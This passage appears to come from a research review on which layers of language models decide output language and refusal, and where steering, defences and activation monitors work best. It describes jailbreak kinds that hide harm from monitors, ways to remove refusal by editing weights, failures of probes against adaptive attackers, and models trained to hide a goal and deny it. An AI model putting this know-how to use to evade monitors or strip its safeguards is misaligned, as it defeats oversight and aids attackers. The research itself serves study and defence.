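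Each prompt contains five example translations, followed by the new sentence, the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer replaced the state at the last token of the bad run, one layer at a time, and compared four sources for the replacement.

| Donor | What goes into the bad run | New content from the good run? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | State from the good run on the same sentence | Yes |
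| Shuffled | State from a good run on another sentence | No, only the wrong content |
| Average | Mean state over all good runs | No |
| Average difference | The bad run's own state, plus the mean good state minus the mean bad state | No |

If all four have the same effect, the effect cannot depend on the content of the sentence. If only the matched donor produces the effect, the state must carry that content.

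The first test on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, used six pairs of translation directions in which the good run translated into English. Outputs were scored with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Patching had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one, and the two averaged donors did about as well. In these pairs, 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English. Matching the donor made little difference, so the last prompt token at layer 16 carries a signal to write English but no usable content.

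Content transferred one layer later, at layer 17. In pairs where both runs had the same target language, the matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17, as the wrong sentence's state began to make translations worse. The result was clearer on a reading test with four answer options. Accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled donor never rose much above chance.

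When the donor run had a target language other than English, the output mostly switched language only from layers 22 to 24. Qian and Scherrer therefore describe three stages: a default to English, then the content, then the specific target language. They found the same order in two other models.

| Model | Layers | English | Content | Specific target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 (47%) | 17 (50%) | 24 (71%) |
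| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 (56%) | 19 (59%) | 28 (88%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |

The boundary between English and content is less sharp in Llama. Its switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already had a small 0.74-point advantage at layer 13. All three models are base models without chat training, so the layers may differ in a chat model.

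Every donor in the English test came from a prompt that asked for English, so the patching shows when that request reaches the last token. It doesn't show that a model asked for Swedish first settles on English, which is what calling English the "default" implies. The evidence for a default comes from the logit lens. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, English function words rose from about 1% of the probability at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by the last layer. But the source sentence was in English, and a lens can show English words for the reasons Wendler and colleagues gave.

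### Is the target language really settled at layer 24?

The evidence that the specific target language is settled late is the weakest of the three. The figures in the table come from two pairs of closely related languages, Nynorsk-Swedish and Ukrainian-Russian. In Gemma, patching produced the donor's language in at most 12% of the Nynorsk-Swedish cases and 8% of the Ukrainian-Russian ones. The reported layer is a median over only the cases that switched, roughly 18 of 148 sentences for the first pair and 12 of 151 for the second. In Llama, the two pairs had only 46 and 45 sentences to begin with.

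Language pairs with different scripts give better evidence. Patching switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases and to Hindi in up to 42%. Even so, most outputs kept their original language at every layer.

An exception in the same study suggests that the model has information about the target language much earlier. Gemma translates very poorly into Kashmiri. When the bad run was supposed to produce Kashmiri and the donor came from a run that produced Russian or Ukrainian, the donor's state was enough to make the model write in Cyrillic script from layer 17 (50% depth) onward. Qian and Scherrer reasonably attribute this to the model's weakness in Kashmiri, but the same reasoning makes layer 24 a less reliable estimate for the other languages. Layer 24 may be where a donor becomes strong enough to override the rest of the prompt, and the model may have represented the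 target language well before that.

Dumas and colleagues found that the 32-layer Llama-2-7B settles its output language early. They copied the last token's state from a prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian into a prompt to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese.

| Layer of the copy | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

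From layer 12 (38% depth), the copied state changed the output language to Italian, but it changed the content only at later layers. The two studies use different models and measure different outputs. Dumas and colleagues looked only at the first token of a one-word answer, while Qian and Scherrer identified the language of a whole translation. The order of language and content may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found that models settled content before language when recalling facts.

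The main remaining evidence that the output language is settled in a late layer comes from the logit lens. When Gemma translates from English to Russian, Cyrillic characters have only 5% to 10% of the probability through layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the last layer. The probability of Chinese characters also rises at layer 24, and the probabilities of the letters that distinguish the related languages diverge only from that layer on. These figures show only where the target language becomes visible in the logit lens, which may not be where the model settles it.

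### How other tokens can hold the choice

Qian and Scherrer replaced the last token's state only while the model computed the first token of its translation. For every later token, the model could draw on the original prompt, which named the language and included five examples in Nynorsk. So even a swap after the final layer, which forces the model to output the donor run's first token, can leave the rest of the sentence in Nynorsk.

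This could explain why the result depends so much on the donor's language. At layer 24, patching still switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English but hardly any to Swedish. An English first word strongly cues the model to continue in English, but a Swedish first word may look like a Nynorsk one and do little to keep the model from returning to the language of the examples. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that other positions may carry the signal but did not test this explanation.

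Attention heads can pick up the output language from examples in the prompt. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models five example translations without naming either language. They then spoiled the examples by mixing several target languages, and restored the output of one head at a time to see which brought back the right prediction. Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, had a large effect. A similar test for meaning, with the translations replaced by unrelated sentences, identified a mostly different set of heads.

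Gemma-3-12B translated a bare sentence, with no examples or instructions, when researchers added the average outputs of about 1% of each kind of attention head as it wrote each token. It translated about as well as it did with explicit instructions. Switching off the language heads in a normal prompt stopped models from writing in the right language. A few heads can therefore collect information about the target language from earlier tokens, and can do so again at every new token.

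In everyday prompts, the cues may be spread even more widely. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that mix English and Korean without specifying a reply language. Models replied in English more often as the share of Latin letters grew, and they tended to use the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its grammatical role. In the break-in example, a long English system prompt could make an English reply more likely, while the French request at the end could make a French reply more likely.

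A better test of commitment would swap the states at the target language's name and at the translated examples, and find the last layer at which the swap still changes the language of the whole reply. Qian and Scherrer swapped the tokens of the source sentence in some pairs and found no effect, but they report no such test for the tokens that specify the target language.

### Steering and sparse features

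*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested steering of output language in two small models, Qwen3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). At each layer, Srivastav found the direction that best separates text in two languages and pushed the model's internal state along it. In Qwen, pushing English output towards Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 (71% to 96% depth). At layer 18, a strong push made 99% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 3% for a push of the same size in a random direction.

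The language can therefore still change very late, though a late push may only raise the scores of Chinese characters. The best layers also depended on the direction of the switch. Pushing from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, while pushing from Spanish to English worked mainly at layers 12 to 17.

Removing the direction while Qwen was writing Chinese, however, had different results depending on the layer. The share of Chinese characters was still 89% after removal in the early and middle layers, but it fell to 18% after removal at the last layer, where the text mostly became English. When the direction is removed early, later layers can presumably recover the language from other tokens or from other directions in the same state.

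Sparse autoencoders allow finer interventions, since a few of their features might represent particular languages. Qian and Scherrer chose three to seven of these features per layer in Gemma-3-4B, removed those for the original target language and added those for English. The share of English output stayed between 0% and 5%, compared with 76% to 97% when they used whole states. At layer 15, where the switch to English begins, the best 50 features accounted for only 48% of the difference between good and bad runs, down from 80% at layer 13.

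Features described the difference between related languages much better, at 91% to 95% in layers 24 and 25, but changing them did not switch the output language either. Copying the whole state there switched it in only 6% to 7% of cases, so this failure is stronger evidence about the position than about the features.

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, had more success with autoencoders that they trained on text in 21 languages. For each language, they took the average difference in features from all the other languages and used it as a steering vector. They chose the layer from two quantities:

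shared part = λ_max / (sum of all λ)

separability = 1 − shared part

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the language vectors. If all the vectors point the same way, the shared part is 1. The rule picks layers where the two quantities are about equal, so that the state still has a common structure but also distinguishes the languages.

The rule identified layers 13 to 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (41% to 47%) and layers 14 and 23 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (33% and 55%). Steering at these layers gave the best balance between producing the right language and keeping the text good. In Llama, steering towards a language other than the one the prompt requested worked best in these middle layers, while reinforcing the requested language worked better in later layers.

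This is consistent with the failure in Gemma-3-4B, because a vector built from all the features captures far more of a language than one built from only a few. The quality of the autoencoder also matters. Llama Scope, an existing set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, hardly steered the output, and Qian and Scherrer found that autoencoders from that family reproduced only 26% to 55% of the model's state.

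### Tuning only the last layers

In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) placed language control in the last layers and tried to repair it there. They looked for the layer where the target language first becomes more probable than English in the logit lens and where the states for the same prompt in different languages begin to diverge. This was layer 55 (86% depth) in the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. In the 30-layer Bloom-7.1B, the states diverged sharply only from about layer 24 (80%). When the whole prompt was in another language, English stayed below 10% in every layer of Bloom, which is further evidence that a model can work without English in its middle layers.

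Qwen often solved a problem but answered in the wrong language, especially when the instructions were in English and the question was not. The researchers made 2,500 training examples from business questions in five languages, each with reasoning in the language of the question, and kept a fifth for validation. They tuned only the last two layers of Qwen and the last layer of Bloom. By their count, this changed 1.5 billion of Qwen's 32 billion parameters and 0.5 billion of Bloom's 7.1 billion. The paper gives the share as 3% to 5%, but Bloom's figures give about 7%.

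The table shows Qwen's results when the instructions are in English and the question is in the target language. In each cell, the first figure is the share of replies in that language and the second is the score on the task.

| Test | Before tuning | All layers tuned | Random layers tuned | Last two layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 8% / 61% | 99.9% / 79% | 98% / 2% | 99.6% / 74% |
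| MGSM (mathematics) | 7% / 57% | 95% / 87% | 54% / 0% | 99% / 85% |
| XQuAD (reading) | 11% / 53% | 100% / 52% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 54% |

Tuning two layers fixed the language about as well as tuning all 64, and the task scores were close. Bloom also replied in the right language about 99% of the time or more on these prompts, though it remained poor at the tasks. Some of the improvement comes from learning a convention, because replying in English to English instructions is not obviously wrong. But Qwen also improved when the whole prompt was in one language, with replies in the right language rising from 66% to 99% on mathematics and from 81% to nearly 100% on reading.

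The random layers are less useful as a comparison than they look. Tuning them also produced the right language in 98% of replies on two of the three tests, so changes elsewhere in the network can affect the language too, but the model then failed at the task. Oddly, tuning every layer did not cause this damage. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the training length by testing it on the last layers.

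Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers still represented different languages alike after tuning. Tuning could not have changed those representations for any given prompt, because the middle layers were frozen and run before the tuned ones. The experiment shows that the last two layers can be enough to put an answer into the right language. The states reaching those two layers must therefore have contained both the answer and the language of the question, even when the untuned model would have replied in English.

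## Whether late layers are the easiest place to change behaviour

A late decision looks easy to tamper with, because a small change near the output might reverse it without affecting the rest of the calculation. Only someone who has the model's weights can make such a change, because it means altering the parameters or the internal states. That includes the developer, anyone who downloads an open-weight model and anyone who steals a closed one. A user of a hosted model controls only the text that goes in, and outside researchers face the same limit. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) judged the safety of 15 reasoning models from their text but tested a steering method on only three, all of them open.

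Open weights can still help people attack hosted models, because a jailbreak prompt developed on one model sometimes works on another. Before adding a defence to Mistral-7B, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (*AnchorRep*, 2026) found that prompts developed on other models succeeded against it 36% of the time.

Someone with access to a model's weights doesn't have to focus on the layers near the output. Arditi and colleagues' weight edit changed every layer and removed most refusals in some models. So the depth at which a model settles a behaviour mainly affects how much effort it takes to change that behaviour and how precise the change can be.

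### A fixed push after the last layer

The simplest late change adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the state h after the last layer. Without the final rescaling, the scores become

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

where W is the unembedding matrix. The second term does not depend on the prompt. It gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty, which is the same for a cake recipe as for a break-in, and the same at the hundredth token as at the first.

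Suppose the push raises "Désolé" by 4 points relative to "Voici". If "Voici" was ahead by 3 points for the break-in and by 7 for the cake recipe, the model refuses the break-in request and still answers the cake one. If "Voici" was ahead by 3 for both, the model refuses both. The push can make the model more or less cautious overall, but the model can distinguish the two requests only through the scores it had already computed.

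The final rescaling complicates this slightly. In most current models it divides the state by its overall size, written rms(h) here, so that

new scores = (rms(h) / rms(h + αv)) · old scores + (α / rms(h + αv)) · Wv

The strength of the push now varies with the prompt, but the pattern of bonuses, Wv, stays the same. A push at an earlier layer is less restricted, because the later blocks can change its effect depending on the context.

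A crude intervention at the last layer can still have a large effect by changing the first word of the reply. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve models at mathematics. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word. This vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the same gain.

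The vector one layer earlier worked better, mainly because the last MLP block could process it. In Llama-3.1-8B the last-layer vector helped much less. With greedy decoding, adding the word "Step" to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector keeps making the same words more likely at every later token, where they no longer help.

When a model answers without written reasoning, whether it refuses also depends heavily on its first word, so crudely steering that word could change the outcome. This should have less effect on a reasoning model, whose first word is often "Okay" whether or not it goes on to refuse.

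### What late changes cost in Sarvam-30B

The best evidence on cost comes from attempts to strengthen refusal. Kompella and Mahajan changed the last layer of the 19-layer Sarvam-30B in several ways and counted how many harmful prompts the model now refused after previously complying. They measured the damage to its fluency by perplexity on ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The unmodified model scores about 15, roughly as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

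| Change | Prompts newly refused | Perplexity, relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Last attention block halved | 54% | 1.09 |
| Last attention block cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Last expert block doubled | 50% | 2.16 |
| Last layer's shared expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 |
| Narrow edits to selected attention heads | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 |

Every token uses the shared expert. The 50% result for doubling the expert block comes from only six prompts, and the replies were degraded text instead of clean refusals. The edits to single heads may be stronger than they look, because most of those replies hit the length limit before the model committed to an answer.

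Halving the attention block in the last layer gives the worry some support. This small change reversed about half of the outcomes and made the model refuse only 1 of 35 harmless prompts. It can be this selective because its effect differs from prompt to prompt. Halving the block changes the scores by −½Wa, where a is what the block would have added for a given prompt.

Doubling the expert block also affected each prompt differently, but it did far more damage. Kompella and Mahajan argue that amplifying a block pushes the late states outside their normal range, while weakening one only releases a refusal that was already forming. Weakening has limits too, since cutting the attention block to a quarter did more damage and produced fewer refusals than halving it.

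These figures do not show whether intervening at the last layer damages the model's output less than intervening at the middle layers. Kompella and Mahajan did not measure perplexity for their push towards "harmful" at layer 10, and the tests used different sets of prompts. They also tested only changes meant to increase refusal, and removing refusal could have quite different side effects.

The side effects were partly similar in the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B. Weakening the attention block that opposes refusal left perplexity unchanged, though the paper doesn't report the refusal rate. Amplifying the late expert blocks raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and the model broke down when they were amplified by a factor of more than three.

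### Defences placed at different depths

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested the same defence at several layers of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while writing, compared with how widely it did so while reading the prompt. When attention stays more spread out, the defence shrinks or reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream at the most recent tokens:

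h_out = h_in + ω · R

Here R is what the layer would normally add, and ω falls from 1 towards −1 as the signal builds up. The table shows the results when the defence monitored and changed the same layer. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of 250 questions that merely sound dangerous.

| Layer (relative depth) | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts without a real answer |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60.5% | 7.2% |
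| 8 (25%) | 96.5% | 6.0% |
| 12 (38%) | 99.0% | 1.2% |
| 16 (50%) | 99.0% | 10.8% |
| 24 (75%) | 95.0% | 6.8% |
| 32 (100%) | 96.0% | 96.4% |

When the change was made at layer 32, the model failed to answer between 96.4% and 98.8% of the harmless prompts, even when an earlier layer was monitored. Layer 24 is also late but worked nearly as well as layer 12, so the problem seems specific to the end of the network. When ω reaches −1 at layer 32, the state shifts by twice the layer's normal contribution, and no later layer can correct it before the word scores are computed.

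The model may have been writing broken text rather than refusing. Dang and colleagues count any reply without a substantive answer as a wrongful refusal, so broken text would count as one, and it would also count as blocking an attack. That would explain why the model blocked 96% of attacks but also failed on 96% of harmless prompts. The other settings were probably also tuned for layer 12, which would put the last layer at a disadvantage.

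Wertheizer and colleagues count garbled replies separately. They found that Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence, garbled 77% of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmless prompts. Their own defence trains a model so that its states for harmful prompts no longer resemble those of another model. It worked best at about half depth. When they applied it at late layers of the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the model refused few harmless prompts but attacks kept succeeding, the opposite of what happened at Llama's last layer. But applying it at 43% to 47% of depth made the model unusable. They suggest that training there disrupts safety features while the model is still forming them, so intervening in the middle layers is not always safe.

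*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a layer where a problem is easy to detect can be a poor place to fix it. The study steered Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, away from actions that an attacker had inserted into its task. Steering succeeded if the model dropped the attacker's action and still completed the user's task. The measure of how well the internal signal separated the cases rose from 20 at half depth to 99 at 80% depth. At the highest steering strength, the success rate was 67% at half depth and zero at 80%. The late steering changed the signal the most, so its failure can't be explained by too small a change. However, the success rates could all come from as few as six cases per setting, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

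*Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) reports similar depths for attacks. Changes at about 40% to 60% of depth removed refusal more effectively than changes throughout the network.

Some methods are less sensitive to depth. The steering defence in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) improved average safety at every layer tested, although results varied by type of harm. Lu and colleagues' limit on persona drift worked best at fairly late layers, though at least eight layers followed the last one they changed in both Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

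Defences at very early layers can also fail after further training. In Llama-3.1-8B, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that a standard role-play jailbreak initially succeeded 8% of the time against one defence at layer 8 and 15% of the time against the same defence at layer 16. After further training on harmless data, the success rates were 71% at layer 8 and 10% at layer 16.

The best layer may also differ between prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) builds a two-layer model in which some inputs respond best to steering at the first layer and others at the second, and steering at the wrong layer makes the behaviour worse. In such a model, the layer that is best on average would still be a poor choice for many inputs.

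### Models that stop at a middle layer

If refusal depended mainly on the last layers, a model that skipped them should be easier to jailbreak. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) tested versions of two 32-layer Llama models that stop after layer 15, 18 or 21 to save computing time. They ran the same kind of automated attack on each version, using 50 harmful requests from each of two test sets. HellaSwag and MMLU measure general ability, and guessing scores 25% on either.

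| Model | Stops after layer | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 4% | 2% | 52% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 12% | 0% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21 | 12% | 12% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 (full) | 28% | 28% | 79% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15 | 36% | 46% | 63% | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 (full) | 44% | 54% | 76% | 41% |

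Attacks succeeded much less often against the shallow versions of Llama-3. For Llama-2, the difference was four requests out of 50 on each test set, which could easily be chance. Stopping early did not make attacks more successful in either model.

Low ability could explain the Llama-3 result, since a model has to be able to write a usable answer to give a harmful one. Najmuldeen and Mousavi lean towards this explanation. It fits the version that stops after layer 15, which scores not far above guessing on MMLU. It fits less well for the versions that stop after layers 18 and 21, which match the full model on MMLU, but where attacks succeeded less than half as often as on the full model. However, those two versions score well below the full model on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues a passage, and writing out a harmful plan may be more like that task than like picking an option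 in MMLU.

The study is weak evidence about where refusal forms. Each shallow version has an extra block, trained to imitate the full model's predictions on educational text, and that block may have learned some of what the missing layers do. The study also reports no success rates without an attack, so it does not show whether the shallow versions refuse plain harmful requests as reliably as the full model.

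### Why late changes suit output language

Late changes work much better for output language. Tamo and colleagues made Qwen3-32B reply in the right language by tuning only the last two of its 64 layers. One reason is that the vocabulary is partly divided by language. Chinese characters and Latin letters belong to different tokens, so a change near the output can favour one group over the other whatever the sentence is about.

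By the end of the network, a suitable word in the right language also usually ranks near the top. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of slipping into another language. A token in the wrong language ranked first 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time.

They therefore built a small network that reads the model's final state, predicts which kinds of script may come next and blocks tokens in other scripts. On translations into languages such as Arabic and Korean, it cut the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B's replies with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%. A permanent ban on Latin letters would not work, because an Arabic answer about programming may need the word "Python". So even for language, a good late change has to depend on the context. The network also cannot distinguish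 French from English, because both use Latin letters.

Refusal has no distinctive vocabulary in this sense. "I" can begin a refusal or an ordinary answer, and "lock" can appear in home security advice or a burglar's guide. A fixed set of word bonuses suits truthfulness even less. "Sydney" is false as the capital of Australia and true as its largest city, so raising or lowering its score everywhere would fix one answer and spoil another. Persona probably falls in between, since some personas, such as a pirate, have characteristic words, while a malicious persona can use any vocabulary.

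The comparison with language is not quite fair, because Tamo and colleagues retrained whole layers, which can respond to context in ways that a fixed push cannot. The closest equivalent for refusal is Zong and colleagues' transplant experiment in a 28-layer model, where the MLP blocks of the last four layers produced few refusals by themselves. Unlike Tamo and colleagues, however, they did not retrain those layers for the task.

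## Which layers a monitor should read

A monitor reads the model's states without changing them, so it avoids the damage that late interventions can do. In the TERM defence, changing the last layer ruined most replies to harmless prompts, but a monitor could read that layer without affecting the reply. A monitor can also use any layer where the signal is readable, even if the signal has no causal effect there. The choice of layer therefore depends on how early the warning comes and how much it adds to the text that an operator can already see.

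### How much computation an early warning saves

Stopping a run at an early layer saves little more computation than stopping it at the last layer. Suppose a monitor reads layer 14 of a 32-layer model at the last prompt token and stops the run if it detects a problem. This skips the other 18 layers, or 56% of the computation for that token. But a monitor at layer 32 would also stop the reply before its first word appeared, and a 500-token reply takes 500 passes through 32 layers, or 16,000 layer steps. The 18 skipped layers are only about 0.1% of that.

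The saving is larger for long prompts because the model must also process every prompt token. Stopping at layer 14 on a 10,000-token prompt saves 180,000 layer steps, more than ten times as many as the 500-token reply would take. But this applies only to requests the monitor stops, which should be a small share of ordinary traffic. The model processes prompt tokens in parallel, so stopping early would save much less time than computation.

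The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) use about a millionth of the compute of a separate language model, because they reuse states that the monitored model computes anyway. That saving is available at any layer, so the better reason to read a middle layer is that it may contain information that the reply doesn't show.

### What the last layers add to the reply

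A monitor that predicts refusal from layers near the end of the network mostly predicts the next word. It could be almost perfectly accurate and still be of little use. If the model is about to refuse, the operator has nothing to stop. If the model is about to comply, the monitor gives the same reading for a break-in guide as for a cake recipe. To tell these apart, it also needs to detect whether the request is harmful. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal gives the operator a reason to step in, while a weak harm signal with a strong refusal signal suggests that the model is about to refuse a harmless request.

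The last layer can still add something, because the reply contains only the chosen word, while the scores also show how close the alternatives were. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used this to test eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. After each denial, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and calculated

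self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

A higher score means that the model is closer to admitting a lie. The score distinguished false denials from honest ones with a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for a probe that read six layers. In this test, the middle layers added little to the information in the final scores, even though the model's actual answer was a denial.

### Reading harm instead of refusal

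Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard to use the fact that a model represents harm and refusal separately. It classifies a request by whether the model's state at the last token of the instruction is closer to its states for harmful requests or harmless ones. If the request looks harmful, the operator can cut off the reply.

The choice of token matters at least as much as the choice of layer. Zhao and colleagues averaged over the middle layers and compared several tokens near the end of the prompt. Only the last token of the instruction correctly grouped both the harmful requests that the models accepted and the harmless ones they refused, in all the models tested.

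Across different kinds of successful attack, Latent Guard performed about as well as the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B or better. On persuasive prompts that had worked on Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 17.8%. All these prompts were harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. But Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it doesn't simply flag more.

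Latent Guard remained effective after a model was retrained to accept harmful requests, because the harm signal mostly survives that retraining. A monitor that relied on the refusal signal would have had much less to detect.

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (2026) reports a similar result for seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probes on the middle layers identified harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the reply began, even when the model went on to comply. The paper's detector, Sentinel, combines signals from several depths. It missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did, and its accuracy stayed above 94% under attack.

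### Attacks that weaken the harm signal

Some attacks also hide the harm from this kind of monitor. *HARC* examined successful attacks of three kinds on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

| Kind of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Lower than for harmless prompts | Present | Strong |
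| Disguising the request as code | Near zero | Suppressed | Moderate |

A monitor like Latent Guard should catch the persona attacks but miss many of the others. A refusal signal in the prompt also doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the model complied with the rewording attacks despite that signal.

Rewording the request made the harm signal negative at nearly every layer, and disguising it as code kept the signal near zero throughout, so reading a different layer would not solve the problem. The signal returned while the model was writing the harmful reply, most strongly in layers 8 to 28. For these attacks, the choice of which tokens to monitor therefore matters more than the choice of layer.

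Reading the reply takes longer than reading the prompt. *HARC* averages the states over the first 32 tokens, which take 1,024 layer steps to produce. That is 57 times the 18 steps saved by reading the prompt at layer 14 instead of layer 32, but only 6% of a 500-token reply. The signal from the reply is also less independent, because a text classifier could detect the harmful content too.

*HARC* also complicates the idea that middle layers are the best place to look for harm without refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harm and refusal are most alike around layer 12 (38% depth) and differ most in layers 20 to 28 (63% to 88%). In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, they are distinct through most of the network. To choose where to work, *HARC* gives each layer a score:

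score = (1 − |cos(H, R)|) · (1 − |cos(H′, R′)|) · |cos(H, H′)| · |cos(R, R′)|

H and R are the harm and refusal directions in the prompt, and H′ and R′ are their equivalents in the reply. The score is high when the harm and refusal directions are distinct but each stays roughly the same from prompt to reply. The rule selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama (78% to 88% of the model's depth) and layers 21 to 24 in Qwen (75% to 86%).

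*HARC* uses these layers to train the model so that harm and refusal signals appear together. In Llama, this cut the success rate of one rewording attack from 47% to 6%, but it lowered the code attack's success rate only from 35% to 29%. This fits the measurements in the table, because the training strengthens existing signals, and requests disguised as code produce hardly any.

### Following the signal across layers

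How a signal changes between layers can also be informative. Hoffend (2025) measured how strongly Llama-3.1-70B, an 80-layer model, distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The signal kept growing through the network for ordinary harmful prompts, but for jailbreak prompts it peaked around layer 66 (83% depth) and then fell by 51% before the output. This evidence comes from one informal study of one model, but if the pattern is general, a monitor at the last layer would get only about half of the peak signal on jailbreak prompts.

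HERALD, a monitor described in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), uses such patterns. It measures the harm signal at every layer and describes the resulting curve with seven numbers, including its slope, its curvature and the layer where the signal begins. A network with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt. For jailbreaks, HERALD achieved an F1 score of 98.4 on OLMo2-7B, against 96.9 for the best separate guard model. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. HERALD also beat earlier methods based on internal states by 2.3 to 4.1 points.

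Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a separate classifier for each layer and used the results to decide which layers to skip. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety training, skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal blocked 78% of attacks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to detect doesn't necessarily cause the model to comply.

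### The middle-layer probes behind Gemini's monitors

Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, done on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes in the paper read a single layer from the middle of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They run only on the user's input, so they can flag a request before the reply begins.

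Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on new kinds of data, including prompts close to a million tokens long. They chose each probe's alarm threshold on separate data, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a monitor.

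| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
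| Missed attacks hidden in a story by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both probes read the same layer, so the large differences between them come from how they process and combine the tokens. The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average. The selected probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest one. A similar probe with learned weights, but without these short windows, still missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts.

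The selected probe would raise too many false alarms if used alone. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, then out of a million requests the probe would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and about 7,000 ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a language model to classify only the cases where the probe is uncertain. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error are wide. But they say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

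### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues used a probe to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. For Llama-3.3-70B, they chose layer 31 of 80 (39% depth) using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing. They made that choice with an early version of the probe, so another layer might suit the final version better.

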